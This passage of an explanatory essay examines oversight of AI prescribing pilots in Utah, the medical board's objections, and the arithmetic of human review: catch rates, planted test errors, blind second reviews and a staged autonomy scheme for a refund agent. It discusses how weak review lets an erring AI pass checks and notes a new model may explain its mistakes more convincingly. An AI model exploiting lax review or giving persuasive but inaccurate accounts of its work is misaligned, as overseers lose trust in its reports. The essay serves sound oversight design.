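A bigger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. According to the policy memorandum, pharmacy records lack much of what a full health record may contain, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. Suppose a patient taking metformin for diabetes has failing kidneys and doesn't know it. The AI asks sensible questions, the patient answers honestly, and the physician agrees with the AI's decision to renew because nothing in the conversation suggests a kidney problem. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would miss this error without the blood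 test.

The office considered requiring access to the full record, or a telehealth appointment, for every renewal. It recommended that the AI encourage these but not require them, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could exclude many of them. It also argued that ordinary renewals get little scrutiny, since covering doctors often clear them from a queue. That is a good reason to compare the AI with real clinics instead of an ideal one. But the office concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

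### Changes while the count was running

The state has already tightened the program. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about particular drugs, and the memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. It also proposed that the AI screen for signs of bleeding before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots, and send any positive answer to a physician. Outside experts had vetted the drug list before launch, but further criticism was still useful. Unlike a single count of 250 patients, these proposals treat renewal as many tasks with different risks.

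Doctronic may also make the AI less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where physicians judged it overly cautious. The state's office replied in effect that it was in no hurry, and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic lowers the AI's threshold for approval, earlier reviews will have covered a more cautious version than the one in use. The contract provides for regular updates but doesn't restart the count of patients after an update.

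### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic AI prescribing pilot. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that nobody had consulted the board before the launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot* reports that they wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

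The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety in phase one before moving on, and invited the board to examine the data.

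This answer is reasonable for phase one if the physicians' review works, but the agreement figures don't show that it does. The answer also doesn't address the board's worry about later phases, when the AI will issue renewals before any physician sees them. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

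*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, stated about three months after launch that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians had approved every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of how safe the AI would be working alone. A patient might also never connect a harm to the unsuitable renewal that caused it.

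### Acne prescriptions from Nolla

Utah's next prescribing pilot goes further, because the AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one. Nolla Health's app gives adults an initial prescription for acne based on facial photographs and structured medical questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and that the pilot excludes severe acne.

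*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterward, every day. In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI was prescribing to some patients by October 2026. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

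The only performance figure so far comes from the company, which reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Like Doctronic's 91%, this is an approval rate. Nolla's reviewers can examine the patient's photographs themselves, much as an attending rereads a scan. If they look at the face before reading the AI's recommendation, they get an independent look that Doctronic's physicians lacked.

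Nolla's contract also avoids some of the earlier problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and allows it to share anonymized data with state-vetted outside auditors. Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review. The Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

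### What 250 clean reviews prove

Suppose physicians review one renewal for each of Doctronic's 250 phase-one patients and find no errors. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one renewal in 80. This limit comes from the rule that if n cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the limit would be 3%.

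Real reviewers miss some errors. With an error rate of p and a catch rate of d, a review finds an error only if the AI makes one and the physician notices it, which happens in a share p·d of cases. The limit on the error rate becomes

p ≤ 3/(n·d).

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands. If physicians caught only that share of the AI's errors, 250 reviews that found no errors would show only that the error rate was below about 8.8%. At that rate, the AI would make 22 errors in 250 renewals. The physicians would catch three of them on average, but about one time in 20 they would catch none.

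| Clean reviews | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch a third | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 8.9% | 21.7% |
| 250 (Doctronic's phase one) | 1.2% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's phases one and two) | 0.24% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The 13.6% comes from people approving a coding agent's commands, so it doesn't measure how well Utah's physicians review prescriptions. Doctronic's record isn't clean either, since its physicians questioned 9% of the recommendations. The table shows that the same record can support very different conclusions depending on the catch rate, which neither company has reported.

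Poor review also makes promotion easier. Under a rule that promotes an AI after 100 reviews with no error found, an AI that gets one case in 20 wrong would pass about 0.6% of the time if reviewers caught every error (0.95¹⁰⁰). If they caught 13.6% of errors, it would pass about half the time. If reviewers signed off without checking, every AI would pass, and the record would contain no information about its work. The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule, which relies on how often people correct an agent, has the same weakness.

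In the last phase, physicians review only a sample of renewals, so they miss the errors outside the sample and some of those within it. If they review 5% of renewals and catch a third of the errors they see, they find one error in 60 (0.05 × 1/3). On average, 60 wrong renewals would go out for each one they found. That might be tolerable for acne cream but probably not for blood thinners.

### Planted errors

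A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. In phase one, Doctronic could invent a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban and has recently started daily ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The case would enter the queue with a recommendation to renew, and the software would stop the renewal from reaching a pharmacy even if the physician approved it. This avoids the danger that has kept hospitals from planting errors in live charts.

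If physicians stop 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The company should also record how many sound renewals the physicians stop.

Planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. If the AI's summary mentions the ibuprofen, the test shows only whether the physician reads the summary. To test whether the physician also checks the patient's invented health record, the company would list the ibuprofen only there.

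The planted cases should also be rare, because people may look harder when they find errors often. But if one case in 100 is planted, physicians have to review 4,000 cases to see 40 planted errors, far more than phase one contains. In a pilot this small, the company would have to plant errors more often and treat the measured catch rate as an optimistic estimate. Telling physicians in general terms that some cases are planted would be fair to them and might make them more careful, but the company could then rely on the measured catch rate only while it kept planting cases.

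### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another physician examines a random sample of cases without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This measures how well reviewers catch the AI's real mistakes. The sample has to include approved cases, which Doctronic's second physician didn't see.

Suppose both physicians review the same 1,000 renewals. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with six on both lists, and a panel confirms that all are real. The first physician caught six of the second's 10, so her estimated catch rate is 60%. Her 12 errors would then be 60% of the total, so the total would be about 20. Together the physicians found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about four errors that neither found.

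This calculation assumes that the physicians miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone, both physicians will tend to miss the same ones, and the estimated catch rate will be too high. This is a realistic concern, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse than average on the commands that the automated check had missed. Two physicians who read the same AI-gathered history would also both miss the failing kidneys. The second reviewer should therefore have the patient's full record or speak to the patient.

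Using both methods covers some of the weaknesses of each. A company knows exactly how many errors it planted, but it can plant only errors that someone thought of. Blind reviews find mistakes that nobody anticipated.

### A staging scheme for refunds

The same approach works outside medicine. For example, an online shop might have an agent that handles about 100 refund claims a day for undelivered orders under $50. An error is a refund for a parcel that arrived, a wrong amount, a double payment, or the refusal of a valid claim. The reviewer opens the delivery company's tracking record and the customer's payment history before she sees the agent's explanation, so that she can judge the claim independently.

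| Stage | What the agent may do | What people review | Conditions for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend a refund or a refusal | Every claim, before the shop acts on it | 1,000 claims with at most two errors found; reviewers catch at least 44 of 50 planted errors |
| 2 | Decide claims, with all copies together paying at most $5,000 a day | Every claim, within a day | 3,000 more claims with at most five errors found; reviewers catch at least 44 of 50 new planted errors |
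| 3 | Decide claims under the same daily limit | A random 10%, plus every claim with missing tracking data | None |

The conditions follow from the earlier arithmetic. If reviewers catch 44 of 50 planted errors, or 88%, we can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is at least about 78%. If they then find two errors in 1,000 claims, we can be 95% confident that they would catch errors in less than about 0.63% of claims. Dividing 0.63% by 0.78, to allow for the errors reviewers miss, gives an upper limit of about 0.8% on the agent's error rate. By the same method, finding five errors in 3,000 claims lowers that limit to about 0.45% before the shop moves to sampling. Our confidence in each combined limit is at least 90%, not 95%, because either of the two estimates behind it could be wrong.

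If the reviewers catch only 30 of the 50 planted errors, the agent stays at its current level of autonomy, even if its record looks clean. The shop would then have to fix the review, for example by giving each reviewer fewer claims, and start the count again. Reviewers must also overturn no more than 5% of the agent's sound decisions, so that they can't pass by rejecting everything. A manager who isn't responsible for cutting refund costs makes the final decision on whether to widen the agent's autonomy.

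At stage 3, the agent returns to stage 2 without a meeting if reviewers find three errors in the latest 200 randomly sampled claims. If reviewers catch 78% of errors, an agent that gets 0.5% of claims wrong has about a 4% chance of being demoted on a given 200 claims, while one whose error rate has risen to 5% has about a 98% chance. A single serious error, such as paying someone other than the buyer, sends the agent back to stage 1. The agent also returns to stage 1 if reviewers catch fewer than 15 of the latest 20 planted errors, because people who miss that many can't be relied on to notice when the agent gets worse.

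At stage 3, about 13 wrong decisions occur for each one found in the random sample (1/(0.10 × 0.78)). Since every claim is under $50, wrong refunds would cost the shop less than $650 for each error found, which it can probably afford. A task with larger or irreversible losses should stay at stage 2, or at stage 1 if checking within a day is too late. Complaints may expose additional wrong refusals, but they will seldom expose wrong refunds, because customers rarely report receiving money they aren't owed.

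If the shop changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, the new version goes back to stage 1 and its count of completed reviews restarts at zero. The shop can save some work by running the old and new versions on several thousand stored claims and having a person examine every claim on which they disagree. If a small change in wording alters no decisions, the new version could restart at stage 2. A new tool, such as the power to change a customer's address, always means restarting at stage 1, because the stored claims can't show how the agent will use it.

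The shop should also plant errors again after a new model arrives, even if the reviewers stay the same. Their earlier catch rate was measured on the old model's work, and the new model may write more convincing explanations for its mistakes.
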